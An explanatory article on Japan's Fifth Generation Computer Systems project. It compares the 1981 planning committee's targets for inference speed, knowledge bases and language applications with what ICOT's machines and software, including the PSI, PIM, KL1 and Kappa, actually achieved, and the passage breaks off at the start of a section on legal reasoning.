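# Moto-oka and Stone's 1984 account of Japan's Fifth Generation computer targets, and how the targets turned out

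## The 1984 article and the plan it described

The Fifth Generation Computer Systems (FGCS) project was a Japanese government research program that began in 1982. It was planned to last ten years, and the government later added an eleventh. The goal was a new kind of computer that would use many processors working side by side to draw logical conclusions from large stores of facts and rules, and would communicate with people in ordinary language. Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) paid for the work. A new organization in Tokyo, the Institute for New Generation Computer Technology (ICOT), carried it out, mostly with researchers on loan from the country's computer makers.

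*Fifth-Generation Computer Systems: A Japanese Project* (Moto-Oka and Stone, 1984) gave engineers outside Japan an eight-page account of the project. It appeared in March 1984 in *Computer*, the magazine of the IEEE Computer Society. Tohru Moto-oka, a professor of electrical engineering at the University of Tokyo, had chaired the committee that drew up the plan. Harold S. Stone was a computer architect, a specialist in how the parts of a computer fit together. He had served on the program committee of the field's annual symposium, according to the *Proceedings of the 2nd Annual Symposium on Computer Architecture* (1975). The plan's numerical targets come from the committee's own 1981 report, not from the article.

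### Who drew up the plan, and why

The committee began work in 1979 under the Japan Information Processing Development Center (JIPDEC), a non-profit backed by government and industry. It had two years to decide what kind of computer would be needed in the 1990s and how Japan might build one. Moto-oka's colleagues came from universities, state laboratories, Hitachi, Fujitsu, Toshiba, the telephone company NTT and, in one case, a bank. JIPDEC published their findings in the fall of 1981 as *Preliminary Report on Study and Research on Fifth-Generation Computers 1979-1980*.

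JIPDEC then presented the plan to foreigners at an international conference in Tokyo from October 19 to 22, 1981. Moto-oka chaired the program committee, gave the keynote speech and edited the proceedings, *Fifth Generation Computer Systems*. Kazuhiro Fuchi, not Moto-oka, ran the research that followed, as director of the research center at ICOT (1984). Fuchi had headed the committee's group on basic theory while managing the information sciences division of the state-run Electrotechnical Laboratory.

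Engineers of the period sorted computers into "generations" by their components: vacuum tubes in the first, transistors in the second, integrated circuits in the third and densely packed chips in the fourth. The Japanese planners counted a little differently. Their machine would also use very dense chips, but its ability to reason was supposed to set it apart. *Introduction to the fifth generation*, in the journal *Communications of the ACM*, called it the fifth "by their reckoning". According to the conference minutes in JIPDEC (1982), N. Szyperski, chairman of the West German research organization GMD, praised the name as very good marketing, since it was not too far from the familiar third generation and left room for anything that might come in between.

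Until then MITI had helped Japanese firms follow other countries. S. Okamatsu, who directed electronics policy at the ministry, told the conference that under the old policy Japan developed technologies after other countries had announced them. JIPDEC's committee wanted to stop playing "catch-up" and set its own goals. It argued that Japan had little land and almost no oil but had an educated workforce, and so should live by information industries. It also argued that an economic power had a duty to pay for research at the frontier, and that leading technology would bring the country "bargaining power". Critics accused Japan of exploiting knowledge from abroad and contributing none of its own, and original research with results open to everyone would answer them.

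Some of the committee's hopes extended well beyond computing. It suggested that farming and fishing might become productive enough to make Japan fully self-sufficient in food. Nobody attached a test to such hopes, so they are no use for judging the project.

The committee complained that computers, developed as calculating machines, handled sentences, speech and pictures badly. It also said that software had come to cost more than hardware, and that the mass of existing programs kept designers tied to old designs. Faster components would help only up to a point, since no signal travels faster than light, so the committee looked to parallel processing, in which many processors share a job. It expected that within a few years one chip would hold about 100,000 gates (elementary switching circuits), as many as a large processor of the day. Processors would then be cheap enough to use in large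 numbers, but someone would still have to find a way to divide the work among them.

### Logic programming and the LIPS

The committee's answer was logic programming. A conventional program is a list of instructions that the machine carries out in order. In logic programming the programmer states facts and rules, and the computer derives answers from them. Prolog is the best-known language of this kind. A complete Prolog program can be as short as this:

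```
parent(anna, ben).
parent(ben, chloe).
grandparent(X, Z) :- parent(X, Y), parent(Y, Z).
```

The first two lines are facts: Anna is a parent of Ben, and Ben is a parent of Chloe. The third line is a rule that X is a grandparent of Z if X is a parent of some Y and Y is a parent of Z.

If someone now asks whose grandparent Anna is, the computer looks for a rule whose conclusion fits the question, finds the third line and puts Anna in place of X. That leaves two conditions. The first fact satisfies one, with Ben as Y, and the second fact satisfies the other, with Chloe as Z. The answer is Chloe, although no line of the program states that Anna is Chloe's grandparent. The computer can also answer the reverse question, who Chloe's grandparent is, without any new code.

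The project measured speed in logical inferences per second (LIPS). JIPDEC's committee defined one LIPS as "one inference operation of syllogism per second". It estimated that one inference took an ordinary computer between 100 and 1,000 instructions, and that machines of the day reached roughly 10,000 to 100,000 LIPS. The question about Anna takes three inferences, one to apply the rule and one for each fact, so those machines would answer it in about 30 to 300 millionths of a second. The committee wanted a machine that could reach 100 million to 1 billion LIPS.

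LIPS is an imprecise unit. The committee's own estimate of how many instructions make up one inference spans a factor of ten. Matching two short names takes far less work than matching two long expressions, yet each counts as one inference. A badly written program can also make millions of inferences that lead nowhere, so a high LIPS figure doesn't guarantee quick answers.

A logic program, which consists of facts and rules, leaves much of the order of its steps open, so it is easier to split among processors than a conventional program, which fixes that order. For example, if Anna had three children, three processors could look for her grandchildren at the same time, each checking one child. JIPDEC's committee believed that inference contained a great deal of this kind of parallelism and expected "data flow" machines to exploit it. In these machines, each operation starts as soon as its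 inputs are ready, without a central list of steps.

Logic also suited the storage of knowledge. The fact that Anna is a parent of Ben can be stored as a row in a database table, with one column for parents and another for children. A large database of this type is already a collection of facts that a logic program can reason from, and the committee planned its knowledge store around such tables. Robert Kowalski (1984), one of the founders of logic programming, made a similar case for the Japanese choice, arguing that logic had a major contribution to make to artificial intelligence, databases and software specification, and that it could take advantage of new multiprocessor machines. One language could then connect chips, databases and programs that reason.

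Even the tiny example shows a gap in the argument. The rule's two conditions share the unknown Y, so a processor that starts on the second condition cannot do much useful work until another has worked through the first and found Ben. People had to build machines and run programs on them to find out how much parallelism a real program would offer and how much time the processors would lose waiting for each other.

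The committee seems to have known that its plan was a gamble. It wanted the project's first programming language to center on Prolog, but it left the choice of hardware open. It listed six candidate designs, including a logic programming machine, a data flow machine, a machine for relational database operations, and an improved version of the conventional computer.

### The machine and the timetable

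JIPDEC's committee divided the future computer into three functions, each corresponding to a part of existing computers. The problem-solving and inference function would replace the central processor. Knowledge base management would replace main memory and the file system; a knowledge base is a store of facts and rules that a program can search and reason from. The intelligent interface would replace the input and output channels, and would use speech, pictures and ordinary language. A general-purpose machine would have all three functions in similar proportion, but a buyer with specialised needs could have one of them enlarged. All the machines, from personal computers to the largest, would share a programming language.

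The committee also wanted working applications, including a typewriter that took dictation and programs that could translate between languages, answer questions in professional fields, and play the board game Go. In all, it listed 26 research themes in seven groups.

Okamatsu gave the conference the timetable. Basic technology would take the first three years and subsystems the next four, and the last three would go to joining the subsystems into a complete prototype. The committee's report fills in what each stage was for:

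| Stage | Length | Main work |
|---|---|---|
| Initial | 3 years | Compare the six hardware designs by simulation and trial machines; write the first version of the programming language; build personal Prolog machines for the researchers themselves |
| Intermediate | 4 years | Cut the six designs to three; build a medium-sized experimental machine with custom chips; try the applications at reduced size |
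| Final | 3 years | Cut the designs to one or two; build the prototype and the full-size applications |

The report names 1990 as the target year for the prototypes, assuming a prompt start. But MITI was still arguing with the Ministry of Finance over funding when the conference met in October 1981, and the funded ten-year project began only in 1982 and ran to 1992. Prototypes still unfinished in 1990 would therefore have missed the report's target but not the project's deadline.

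JIPDEC's committee was also fairly candid about the limits of its targets. It said that a rigid target was difficult to set for long-term research. It asked for clear interim targets every three or four years, as the criteria for judging the work, and allowed the project to amend the final target if technology elsewhere had changed. It considered finding out early that an approach led nowhere just as important as success. This is sensible advice for managing research, but it leaves an outsider with two possible yardsticks, the 1981 figures and whatever the project later replaced them with. A project can meet its revised targets and still fall far short of the original ones.

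Moto-oka and Stone's article appeared during the initial stage. According to an interview with Fuchi in Creative Computing (1984), ICOT had 42 researchers by April 1984: three from MITI, four from NTT and 35 from eight companies. Their employers had lent them for three years, and more than half planned to stay longer. This was a small staff for a project with 26 themes, but the plan had always been for the center to have manufacturers do much of the building.

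### Reactions abroad

The foreign guests in 1981 were polite, but several were unconvinced. In the minutes that JIPDEC printed, J.-L. Lions, president of the French computing institute INRIA, agreed with most of the goals but thought the planners had not consulted users enough. He also wanted to know whether a country that cooperated with Japan would see all the results. P. J. Riganati of the US National Bureau of Standards had heard many people call the project too broad. He would not judge that without knowing its resources, and suggested that the planners publish a formal list of what the project was not. C. Read, from a research organization owned by the big British banks, had grave reservations about any plan that covered only the engineering and not what society wanted the machines for. Szyperski doubted some of the design assumptions and could not believe that Japanese industry would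 wait ten years to bring out products.

The criticism most grounded in engineering came from a Japanese panelist, I. Toda of NTT. He had found it extremely difficult to design a general-purpose machine from the outset in a field where nobody had enough experience yet. He advised building systems for particular applications first, from which the outline of a general machine would gradually emerge. He added that turning basic research into products would take more than ten times the effort of the research itself. A visitor from the American computer maker Digital wanted many expert systems (programs that apply a specialist's knowledge) built soon, to learn which problems were critical. Digital already used such systems internally.

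Moto-oka accepted part of this criticism in his closing remarks. He took the main criticism to be that the project seemed to have ignored its applications, which he attributed to a lack of resources. He did not offer to change the order of work. He compared the project to the space shuttle, a vehicle for experiments whose results nobody could know in advance.

The project soon became a subject of argument in print. *A View Of The Fifth Generation and Its Impact* (Warren, 1982), in *AI Magazine*, gave a personal view of the plan and its significance, and discussed the reactions it had drawn within a year of the conference. The most vocal Western commentators saw the project as a threat. Edward Feigenbaum, a Stanford pioneer of expert systems who had lectured at the 1981 conference, wrote a book about it with the science writer Pamela McCorduck. In an extract in *Creative Computing* (1984),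 they quoted the committee's line about bargaining power and concluded that success would give Japan leverage over all kinds of industries, at home and abroad.

The line does appear in the committee's report, so they did not invent the motive. But the threat depended on the machines working and on firms then selling them, and MITI had promised neither. Okamatsu had told the conference that the state would support only basic research, in fields too slow and too risky for private companies. H. Schorr of IBM, speaking from the floor, had also seen the plan as high-risk research in which a lot would succeed and some things would fail.

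The alarm helped researchers defend their budgets, and Western computer scientists used the project's publicity to press their governments for action. Britain's Alvey Programme, the American Strategic Computing Program and the European Community's Esprit followed. The Canadian report *Fifth Generation Computing* (1984) noted that all three heavily emphasized the same fields as ICOT's work.

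## The parallel inference machine

The most exact promise made by JIPDEC's committee was a speed of 100 million to 1 billion LIPS. The bottom of that range was 1,000 times the speed of the fastest computers of 1981, and the top was 100,000 times the speed of the slowest. The committee equated one inference with 100 to 1,000 ordinary instructions, so the target was equivalent to 10 billion to 1 trillion instructions per second.

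The committee hoped to reach the target speed by using many processors. Kahaner (1993), in *Fifth Generation Computer System (FGCS) summary*, reports that the planned prototype was to have a thousand processors, according to Koichi Furukawa, one of the project's original planners. Each would then need to run at 100,000 to 1 million LIPS, one to ten times the speed of the best machine of 1981. They would need to be faster still if a thousand processors did less than a thousand times the work of one.

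The committee's 1981 figures don't entirely agree with each other. Its range for the parallel logic programming machine, as a separate research theme, starts at 50 to 60 million LIPS. For the data flow machine, in which each operation runs as soon as its inputs are ready, the committee asked for 1,000 to 10,000 processors and 1 to 10 billion instructions per second. It counted each inference as at least 100 instructions, so the data flow machine, its favorite design, would have reached at most 100 million LIPS, the bottom of the main target.

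### From data flow to the Multi-PSI

The committee favored data flow because it expected the approach to be the core of all its large, fast computers. But it admitted that the theory for combining data flow with logic programming was incomplete, and it put off setting precise targets until the intermediate stage. *Hardware simulator of Reduction-Based Parallel Inference Machine PIM-R* (1985) describes a model of one of the other designs under consideration, a machine that repeatedly rewrites a goal into simpler goals. The paper reports runs of two small programs on eight ordinary Motorola processors, which made good use of the programs' parallelism.

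ICOT based its later parallel machines on neither data flow nor PIM-R. Researchers at the state-run Electrotechnical Laboratory found a practical drawback of data flow by building a data flow machine with 128 processors. William Dally of MIT, who visited them in 1988, reported in the Office of Naval Research's *Scientific Information Bulletin* (1989) that they had concluded pure data flow wastes too much time because the machine has to synchronize on every instruction. They were designing a successor that would synchronize only for larger pieces of work. ICOT arrived at a similar approach through its programming language.

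ICOT also needed computers on which its researchers could write logic programs, so it designed the Personal Sequential Inference machine (PSI), a single-processor workstation with a mouse and a graphical display. In *The Personal Sequential Inference Machine (PSI)*, Nishikawa, Yokota and colleagues estimated its speed at 20,000 to 30,000 LIPS, about as fast as the best-known Prolog compiler of the day on a DEC-2060, a large Digital computer. The designers cared more about memory, arguing that a slow program eventually finishes but one that runs out of memory cannot continue. The DEC-2060 left a Prolog program only 256,000 words, while the PSI could hold 16 million. Each word carried an 8-bit tag, mostly to mark its data type, so the hardware could check types while a program ran.

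The PSI's estimated speed was well below the committee's target of 100,000 to 1 million LIPS for a personal logic machine. The next model, the PSI-II, met that target, reaching 300,000 LIPS by Dally's account. Its processor filled three circuit boards, according to Furukawa, down from more than ten in the first PSI.

ICOT then connected PSIs to make parallel machines, the Multi-PSIs. ICOT's demonstration notes, *Parallel Inference System*, point out that only a network controller had to be designed from scratch, since the processor already existed. The second version had 64 PSI-II processors in a square grid, each with 80 megabytes of memory, and ICOT showed it at its 1988 conference.

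Dally could not get anyone at ICOT to say how long the processors took to send each other messages or switch between tasks, so he guessed 50 to 500 microseconds. A PSI-II running at 300,000 LIPS could make 15 to 150 inferences in that time. If the guess was right, sending a small job to a neighboring processor would often take longer than running it locally, and a program would benefit from 64 processors only if it could be divided into fairly large pieces.

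Dally thought the Multi-PSI impressive as engineering but found few new ideas in it. Joseph Goguen of Oxford, writing in the same issue, was harsher, calling the architecture work "quite ordinary" and behind schedule. The machine had been running for only two weeks, with rather simple programs and no comprehensive performance figures. Goguen also thought it was still an open question how far logic programming could exploit parallelism. This was a fair complaint six years into a ten-year project, although two weeks of operation is too little to judge a machine by.

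### Why Prolog gave way to KL1

The project's programming language changed along with its hardware. The project had begun with Prolog, but according to Furukawa its researchers met one serious problem, a lack of concurrency "in the fundamental framework of Prolog". When a line of reasoning fails in Prolog, the computer goes back to its last choice, cancels every value it has set since then, and tries the next alternative. This is simple on one processor, but on a hundred, when one processor has to cancel a value, others may already have used it. The problem is even plainer for an operating system, which cannot take back a page it has already printed.

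Keith Clark and Steve Gregory in Britain had avoided this in their Relational Language, and Ehud Shapiro in Israel had avoided it in Concurrent Prolog. Both logic languages make the computer commit to a choice and never go back on it. Kazunori Ueda, working on the Japanese project, studied them and produced Guarded Horn Clauses (GHC), which had a simpler syntax and about the same expressive power. ICOT built its Kernel Language 1 (KL1) around GHC.

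A rule in these languages has an extra part, the guard, which stands between the `:-` sign and a vertical bar. Two rules are enough to find the larger of two numbers:

```
max(X, Y, Z) :- X >= Y | Z = X.
max(X, Y, Z) :- Y >= X | Z = Y.
```

To find the larger of 7 and 4, the computer tests the two guards, in either order or both at once. Only the first holds, so the computer commits to the first rule. It discards the second rule for good and carries out what follows the bar in the first, which makes Z equal to 7. If both numbers are 5, both guards hold and the computer may take either rule. If another processor is still working out Y, the computer can't decide either guard yet, so the step waits until the value arrives. This waiting is the data flow idea applied to steps of a program instead of single machine instructions.

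KL1 gives up Prolog's automatic search. Suppose that Anna has two children: Ben, who is childless, and Dora, who has a daughter. When asked for Anna's grandchild, Prolog may try Ben first, find no children, then go back and try Dora. A KL1 program that has committed to Ben cannot go back, so it fails. The programmer has to write out the search, for instance by collecting all of Anna's children in a list and examining each. KL1 also gives up much of Prolog's freedom to run the same rule backwards, from the answer to the question, because a guard waits for its inputs instead of trying possible values for them.

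Goguen called GHC an elegant solution for writing system software but thought that its meaning had "little to do with logic". Chikayama, who worked at ICOT, conceded part of this in *Parallel Basic Software* (1994), where he wrote that giving up automatic search had made KL1 a lower-level language than Prolog. To compensate, ICOT extended a theorem prover called MGTP, which could serve as a higher-level language on top of KL1. The programs that ICOT finally ran in parallel were in a language that leaves the programmer considerably more to decide, which weakens the 1981 argument that logic programs would be easy to run in parallel because they leave the order of steps open.

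Furukawa nevertheless considered GHC the most important achievement behind the project's success, because once KL1 was fixed, one group could build hardware to run it while another wrote software in it. KL1 did not become the single all-purpose language the committee had imagined. Gilles Kahn of the French institute INRIA counted at least five other languages from the project, and wrote in the *FGCS Assessment* that the dream of one language for all purposes was "long gone".

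### PIMOS

ICOT wrote PIMOS, the operating system for its parallel machines, entirely in KL1. PIMOS shared out memory, disks and printers among programs. On a machine with hundreds of processors, requests to a single manager would soon queue up, so PIMOS divided the work among a hierarchy of managers spread over the machine. *OS for Parallel Inference Machines*, an ICOT note, reports that management caused no bottleneck even on the largest configuration then available, which had 256 processors.

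PIMOS also let a program isolate part of its work so that a failure there would not bring down the rest. This matters in a language that cannot backtrack from a failed choice. PIMOS included debugging tools and displays of how evenly the load was spread over the processors. Dally thought PIMOS was more of a programming environment than an operating system.

ICOT's statement *Achievements of the FGCS Project* calls PIMOS the first truly practical parallel operating system and suggests that it could in principle handle up to a million processors. The 256-processor result is decent evidence that it can handle a few hundred, but very weak evidence for a million, because delays and breakdowns that hardly matter on a small machine could become the main problem at that scale.

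### The five machines and their speeds

In 1988 ICOT still aimed to build one Parallel Inference Machine (PIM) with 1,024 processors. By 1992 it had five models instead, each by design a different experiment. *Outline of 5 modules of PIM* gives their maximum sizes:

| Model | Processors | Layout | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIM/p | 512 | 64 clusters of 8, in a hypercube network | Architecture research and parallel software |
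| PIM/m | 256 | Single processors in a grid | Software development, compatible with the Multi-PSI |
| PIM/c | 256 | 32 clusters of 8, joined by a crossbar switch | Architecture research and parallel software |
| PIM/k | 16 | One cluster with layered fast memory | Connecting more processors within a cluster |
| PIM/i | 16 | 2 clusters of 8 | Experiments on the design of a cluster |

Processors in the same cluster share one memory and can exchange data quickly, but processors in different clusters have to send messages over a slower network. In the PIM/m, every processor has its own memory and communicates only by messages, as in the Multi-PSI.

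The five machines had 1,056 processors between them, which fits the "about 1,000 processors in total" in ICOT's statement of achievements. But no program could use them all, because the five machines had different designs. The largest, the PIM/p, had 512 processors, half the planned number. The IPSJ Computer Museum, run by Japan's computing society, also lists it with 512.

The one-page note *What is PIM?* contains ICOT's main speed figures. It gives 300,000 to 600,000 reductions per second for each processor of the PIM/p and PIM/m, and about 250 million for a full PIM/p. It gives no speeds for the other three models. A reduction is one step of a KL1 program, in which the computer commits to a rule and replaces a goal with the rule's right-hand side.

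If a reduction counts as an inference, 250 million per second is two and a half times the target's lower bound of 100 million and a quarter of its upper bound of 1 billion. The speed of the single processors also falls within the planned range of 100,000 to 1 million. But even with perfectly efficient parallelism, the planned thousand processors would have reached only 300 to 600 million at that speed, and reaching the upper bound would have taken roughly 1,700 to 3,300.

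The 250 million figure appears to be calculated rather than measured. It equals 512 processors multiplied by about 490,000 reductions each, and the note introduces it with the word "thus". ICOT's description of PIMOS, from the same set of notes, lists 256 processors as the largest configuration available. For a PIM/m of that size, the same calculation gives 77 to 154 million.

Independent evaluators did not settle whether the PIM had met its speed target. Sten-Åke Tärnlund, a Swedish logic programming researcher whom ICOT asked for an opinion, put a PIM at about 100 million LIPS and concluded that the project had "more than reached" its target. That figure only equals the bottom of the target range. In *FGCS Project Evaluation Report*, Tärnlund added that these "may not quite be the original LIPS". Furukawa's figures imply about 200,000 LIPS for one PIM processor, or roughly 100 million for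 a full PIM/p and 50 million for a PIM/m. Furukawa also estimated that a PIM was only about two and a half times as fast as a Multi-PSI at parallel work.

Furukawa forecast that the top of the range could be reached by 2000 if chips kept improving at the usual rate. One board would then hold about ten processors and reach 20 million LIPS, and a large cabinet would hold 500 to 1,000 processors. Fifty such boards would total 1 billion LIPS. This forecast was cautious by the standards of 1981 and put the upper target about eight years after the original deadline.

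### What the figures leave out

ICOT measured its speeds with a program called append, which joins two lists. It goes through the first list one element at a time, using one reduction for each. The program does no searching and makes almost no choices, and processors don't need to communicate if each one is joining its own lists. The measured speed is therefore a peak, and an application will usually run more slowly.

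ICOT's note also equates 250 million reductions per second with 3.6 billion ordinary instructions per second. That is about 14 instructions per reduction, far below the 100 to 1,000 per inference that the committee had assumed in 1981. Part of the difference is a real gain, because the PIM had better compilers and special instructions for logic programs. Another part is probably that a step of append is unusually easy. The PIM/p therefore met the committee's target in inferences per second, but reached only about a third of the 10 billion instructions per second at the bottom of the target range.

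Kumon and Hatazawa (1994), in *The Evaluation of Parallel Inference Machines*, compared KL1 systems on a second program, life, as well as on append, and found that life showed "quite a different aspect". They also measured the machines' communication separately, because single-processor speed cannot show it.

Chikayama, who led much of the KL1 work, reported that delays between processors were considerable even with the PIM's special hardware. Within a cluster of eight processors, the system could distribute work automatically and reasonably well. Across clusters, programmers had to keep data close to the processor that needed it. For many problems they did this without losing much parallelism, a more useful result than the peak speed, though harder to quantify. The software was also immature in 1992, and over the next two years ICOT more than doubled the overall speed of KL1 on the same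 PIM/p hardware.

### Ordinary processors

Meanwhile, ordinary computers had become much faster. Keith Clark, whose work with Gregory had helped to inspire KL1, evaluated the project in June 1992 and mostly admired it. But he wrote in *FGCS Project Evaluation Report* (Clark 1992) that $5,000 workstations running the latest Prolog compilers gave "comparable performance" to a PSI. He gave no measurements, and he was comparing workstations with the PSI, not the PIM, which had hundreds of processors to a workstation's one.

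ICOT described the PIM as the most powerful symbol processor in the world. Clark answered that, to be convincing, ICOT should run KL1 and PIMOS on a standard multiprocessor and compare the two machines. He also asked whether ICOT had needed to build five PIMs, though he admitted that computer architecture was not his field.

ICOT did part of this test itself in the two-year project that followed. Its programmers wrote KLIC, a version of KL1 for ordinary Unix computers, which translates a KL1 program into C for a standard compiler to process. They then moved the single-processor part of KLIC to the PIM/p, so that both versions of KL1 ran on the same processor. Only the original used the special features that ICOT had built into the processor for logic programs.

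On average the two were about equally fast. Chikayama had not expected this and offered several explanations. The original included extra machinery for sharing work among processors, which the single-processor KLIC omitted. It also used 64 bits to store a memory address where KLIC used 32, so less of its data fitted in fast memory. The hardware's special support for recycling memory as soon as a program had finished with it was not worth the overhead in ordinary use. KLIC was much slower at making a step wait for data, but few applications did this often.

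KLIC was also fast on ordinary workstations, running standard test programs about twice as fast as the machine code produced by SICStus, a widely used Prolog system. Much of the advantage came from not having to search, since a program that never backtracks doesn't need to record how to return to an earlier point.

These results are strong evidence against special processors for logic programming, at least when single processors are compared, but weaker evidence against the rest of the machine. Kumon and Hatazawa found that when KLIC ran on several computers, its speed depended entirely on PVM, the general-purpose software that carried its messages. The PIM had its own network for carrying messages, and ICOT's programmers had to redesign some of their software to send fewer messages before it would run well without such a network.

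The language thus outlived the machines that ICOT had designed for it. KLIC let other researchers run KL1 programs on computers they already owned. The programs could also call routines written in C, which the PIM had not allowed. According to Chikayama, the PIM's methods of parallel execution had been so entangled with the core of the system that trying out a new one was very hard, so KLIC kept them in separate modules, even though this made it somewhat slower. Shapiro's line of work has also continued with GLP, a concurrent logic language from 2026.

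## Knowledge bases and communication in ordinary language

JIPDEC's committee wanted the finished computer to hold 20,000 rules and 100 million data items of about 1,000 bytes each, or 100 gigabytes in all. The computer was to find the knowledge needed for an inference within several seconds. The interim target was 2,000 rules and 1 million items, which left a tenfold increase in rules and a hundredfold increase in data for the last stage of the project. Elsewhere in its report, JIPDEC gives the capacity as 100 to 1,000 gigabytes.

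Special hardware would search the database tables using relational algebra, a small set of operations that take whole tables and produce new ones. Suppose that a table of parents has three rows:

| Parent | Child |
|---|---|
| Anna | Ben |
| Ben | Chloe |
| Carl | Dina |

To find Anna's grandchildren, the machine first selects only the rows with Anna as the parent, which leaves the row Anna, Ben. A join then attaches the rows of the original table that have Ben as the parent, which gives Anna, Ben, Chloe. Finally, a projection drops every column except the grandchild's, which leaves Chloe.

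Prolog gets the same answer by fetching one fact at a time. Relational algebra handles whole tables, which lets many processors each check a share of the rows independently. The committee wanted at least 500 to 600 processors in its relational algebra machine. If 500 processors shared 100 million items, each would have 200,000 items, or about 200 megabytes. Each processor would have to read 50 megabytes per second to finish in four seconds, while a single processor searching all 100 million items would have to read 25 gigabytes per second. An index, which records where each name occurs, avoids most of this reading, but it doesn't help when a search has to check every item.

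By the end of the project, the software that managed the knowledge was also supposed to learn general rules from examples and to hold several "worlds", or sets of assumptions that might contradict each other, in one store. The committee set no numerical target for either goal.

### Delta, Kappa and Quixote

As planned, ICOT began with hardware, and in the initial stage it built Delta, a relational database machine, as a first step towards a knowledge base machine. The committee had expected two lines of machines in the final stage, one for inference and one for databases, with relational algebra at the core of the database line.

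The separate database machine was not part of the final demonstrations. Kappa-P, the database system that ICOT showed in 1992, was a program written in KL1 that ran on the PIM. *Evaluation Report*, an outside assessment of the project, counted this as a strength. Kappa-P and the operating system used the same language, so any improvement to KL1 made both faster without extra work. But ICOT had given up the special hardware that was supposed to make very large searches quick.

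Kappa-P ran a small database system in each cluster of PIM processors. It could split a large table among the clusters, which then searched their parts at the same time. Its tables could also be "nested", meaning that a cell could hold a set of values instead of the single value allowed in an ordinary relational table. One row could therefore list all the known features of a protein.

The 1992 demonstration used protein data. According to ICOT's notes, *Parallel Database Management System*, Kappa-P held three public databases: 60 megabytes of protein sequences, 150 megabytes of protein structures, and 1 megabyte containing 508 patterns that help biologists guess what a protein does. Searching for a pattern means checking every sequence. Kappa-P sent the user's search program to each cluster and collected only the results, instead of gathering all the data in one place and redistributing it.

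The three databases add up to 211 megabytes, about a fifth of the interim target and 0.2% of the final one. ICOT loaded what biologists had published, so the total is little evidence of how much Kappa-P could have held. But the demonstration was far too small to test the system at the scale the committee had in mind. The notes give no query times to compare with the target of several seconds, and they describe the savings in communication as expected rather than measured.

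Quixote, a language for representing knowledge, ran on top of Kappa-P. Yokota (1994), in *From Databases to Knowledge-Bases*, describes it as a deductive object-oriented database language. It was deductive because it could derive new facts from stored ones, as a logic program does, and object-oriented because it grouped facts around things and kinds of things, so a fact about proteins in general did not have to be repeated for each protein.

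In its *Overview of The Fifth Generation Computer Systems Project*, ICOT called Quixote and Kappa-P the largest systems anyone had built on a parallel machine in a parallel language. This claim is about program size, and ICOT didn't accompany it with a count of the rules Quixote had handled, which is what's needed for comparison with the target of 20,000 rules. In *Report on FGCS Project*, an evaluator was more impressed by Quixote's design and listed it among the project's true innovations, as opposed to known methods that faster hardware had made practical.

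By December 1994, Kappa no longer needed ICOT's hardware. Kawamura and Kawamura (1994) report in *Parallel Database Management System* that Kappa ran on conventional machines through the KLIC version of KL1.

### The targets for language, speech, pictures and Go

The committee set separate targets for each of its planned applications:

| Ability | Interim target | Final target |
|---|---|---|
| Translation | 5,000 words, as an aid to translators | 100,000 words, several languages, 90% accuracy, at most 30% of the cost of human translation |
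| Question answering | 2,000 words and 1,000 rules | 5,000 words and 10,000 rules, in various professional fields |
| Speech typewriter | Simple sentences, up to several thousand words | 10,000 words, correcting errors by analyzing the meaning |
| Spoken conversation | Several thousand words | 10,000 words, with a grasp of what the speaker means |
| Speaker identification | 50 to 60 people | Several hundred people |
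| Picture retrieval | 10,000 pictures | 100,000 pictures, each found in a tenth of a second on average |
| Go | Amateur 10 kyu | Amateur first dan |

(Go players count down through the kyu grades as they improve, and first dan is the next step up from 1 kyu.)

Several of these targets would have been hard to test. "Natural conversation" had no numerical measure. The committee wanted translations to be 90% accurate, with people handling the remaining 10%, but did not say 10% of what. If it meant sentences, a translator would have to correct one in ten. If it meant words, and the errors fell at random, only about 12% of twenty-word sentences would be free of mistakes, and the translator would have to repair nearly all the rest. Either way, someone would have to read the whole text to find the errors, which makes the cost target harder to reach than one might expect from the accuracy figure.

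### Translation, speech and pictures

From the start, machine translation also had a separate government project, which Nagao (1984) describes. It began in April 1982 and was to last three or four years. The Japan Information Center of Science and Technology compiled its dictionaries of nouns and technical terms, while Kyoto University and the Electrotechnical Laboratory wrote the software, the grammar and the verb dictionaries. Makoto Nagao of Kyoto University had sat on the committee that planned the FGCS project.

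By March 1986 the translation project could translate entries for electrical engineering papers between Japanese and English. This is a much narrower task than general translation, since such texts cover one subject and repeat the same terms. Nagao (1989) judged that the work had proved the "potential practicality" of the system, which others were then adapting for practical use. The project also encouraged private firms to start similar ones, and several of these firms released commercial translation systems.

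MITI gave its next translation project to another organization too, CICC, a body for international cooperation in computing, which was to build a system for Chinese, Indonesian, Malaysian, Thai and Japanese (Funaki 1993). Work began in 1987. The system used an interlingua, an intermediate representation of meaning. Direct translation among five languages needs a separate set of rules for each of the 20 ordered pairs, while an interlingua needs only ten programs, one into it and one out of it for each language.

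ICOT's own contribution was more general. Fuchi (1987), in *The FGCS Project and Machine Translation Systems*, told a translation conference that the project offered basic technologies for future information systems, including machine translation. He also argued that logic programming was extremely well suited to processing natural language. This might well have helped people building translators, but nobody can check it against the target of a 100,000-word vocabulary.

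The program of the final conference, *International Conference on Fifth Generation Computer Systems 1992 Demonstrations* (1992), lists three language systems: Dulcinea, which generated texts that argue for a position; Laputa, which processed language in parallel; and an experimental program that analyzed the structure of a discourse. It has no entry for translation, speech recognition, speaker identification or picture retrieval, but seven for the design of electronic circuits. The list is an incomplete record of ICOT's work, since it omits a Go program that ICOT's researchers say they showed there. Still, if ICOT had had a speech typewriter or a translator close to the 1981 targets, the conference would have been the obvious place to show it.

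Talking with machines remained a goal for the Japanese government long after the project ended. NISTEP, a government institute for science policy, described a plan by the Cabinet Office's science council to give machines "advanced communication skills to understand and interact with humans". The council allowed ten years for it, as the committee had in 1981.

### DUALS

ICOT's early work on language understanding produced a system called DUALS. Kahaner reports Furukawa's account that ICOT wrote DUALS in CIL, a logic programming language made for the purpose. CIL was designed to handle incomplete information and drew on situation theory, which treats the meaning of a sentence as information about a situation.

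The sentence "Anna sold the car", for example, identifies the seller and the object sold but not the buyer or the price. A CIL program could represent the sale as a record with four slots, two of them still empty. It could also state constraints between slots, such as that the buyer of the car is its new owner. If a later sentence says that Ben now owns the car, the program can use this constraint to infer that Ben was the buyer and fill that slot.

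This is a sensible way to treat ordinary language, because speakers leave out most of what their listeners can work out. But somebody has to write the constraints, and everyday conversation draws on an enormous number of them. Furukawa presented DUALS as an application of CIL and gave no vocabulary size or test score, so its performance cannot be compared with the targets for question answering or conversation.

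### HELIC-II and the theorem prover MGTP

The legal reasoning program HELIC-II came closest to the committee's idea of a machine that answers questions in a professional field. It used both statutes and past cases because statutes don't fully define some of their terms.

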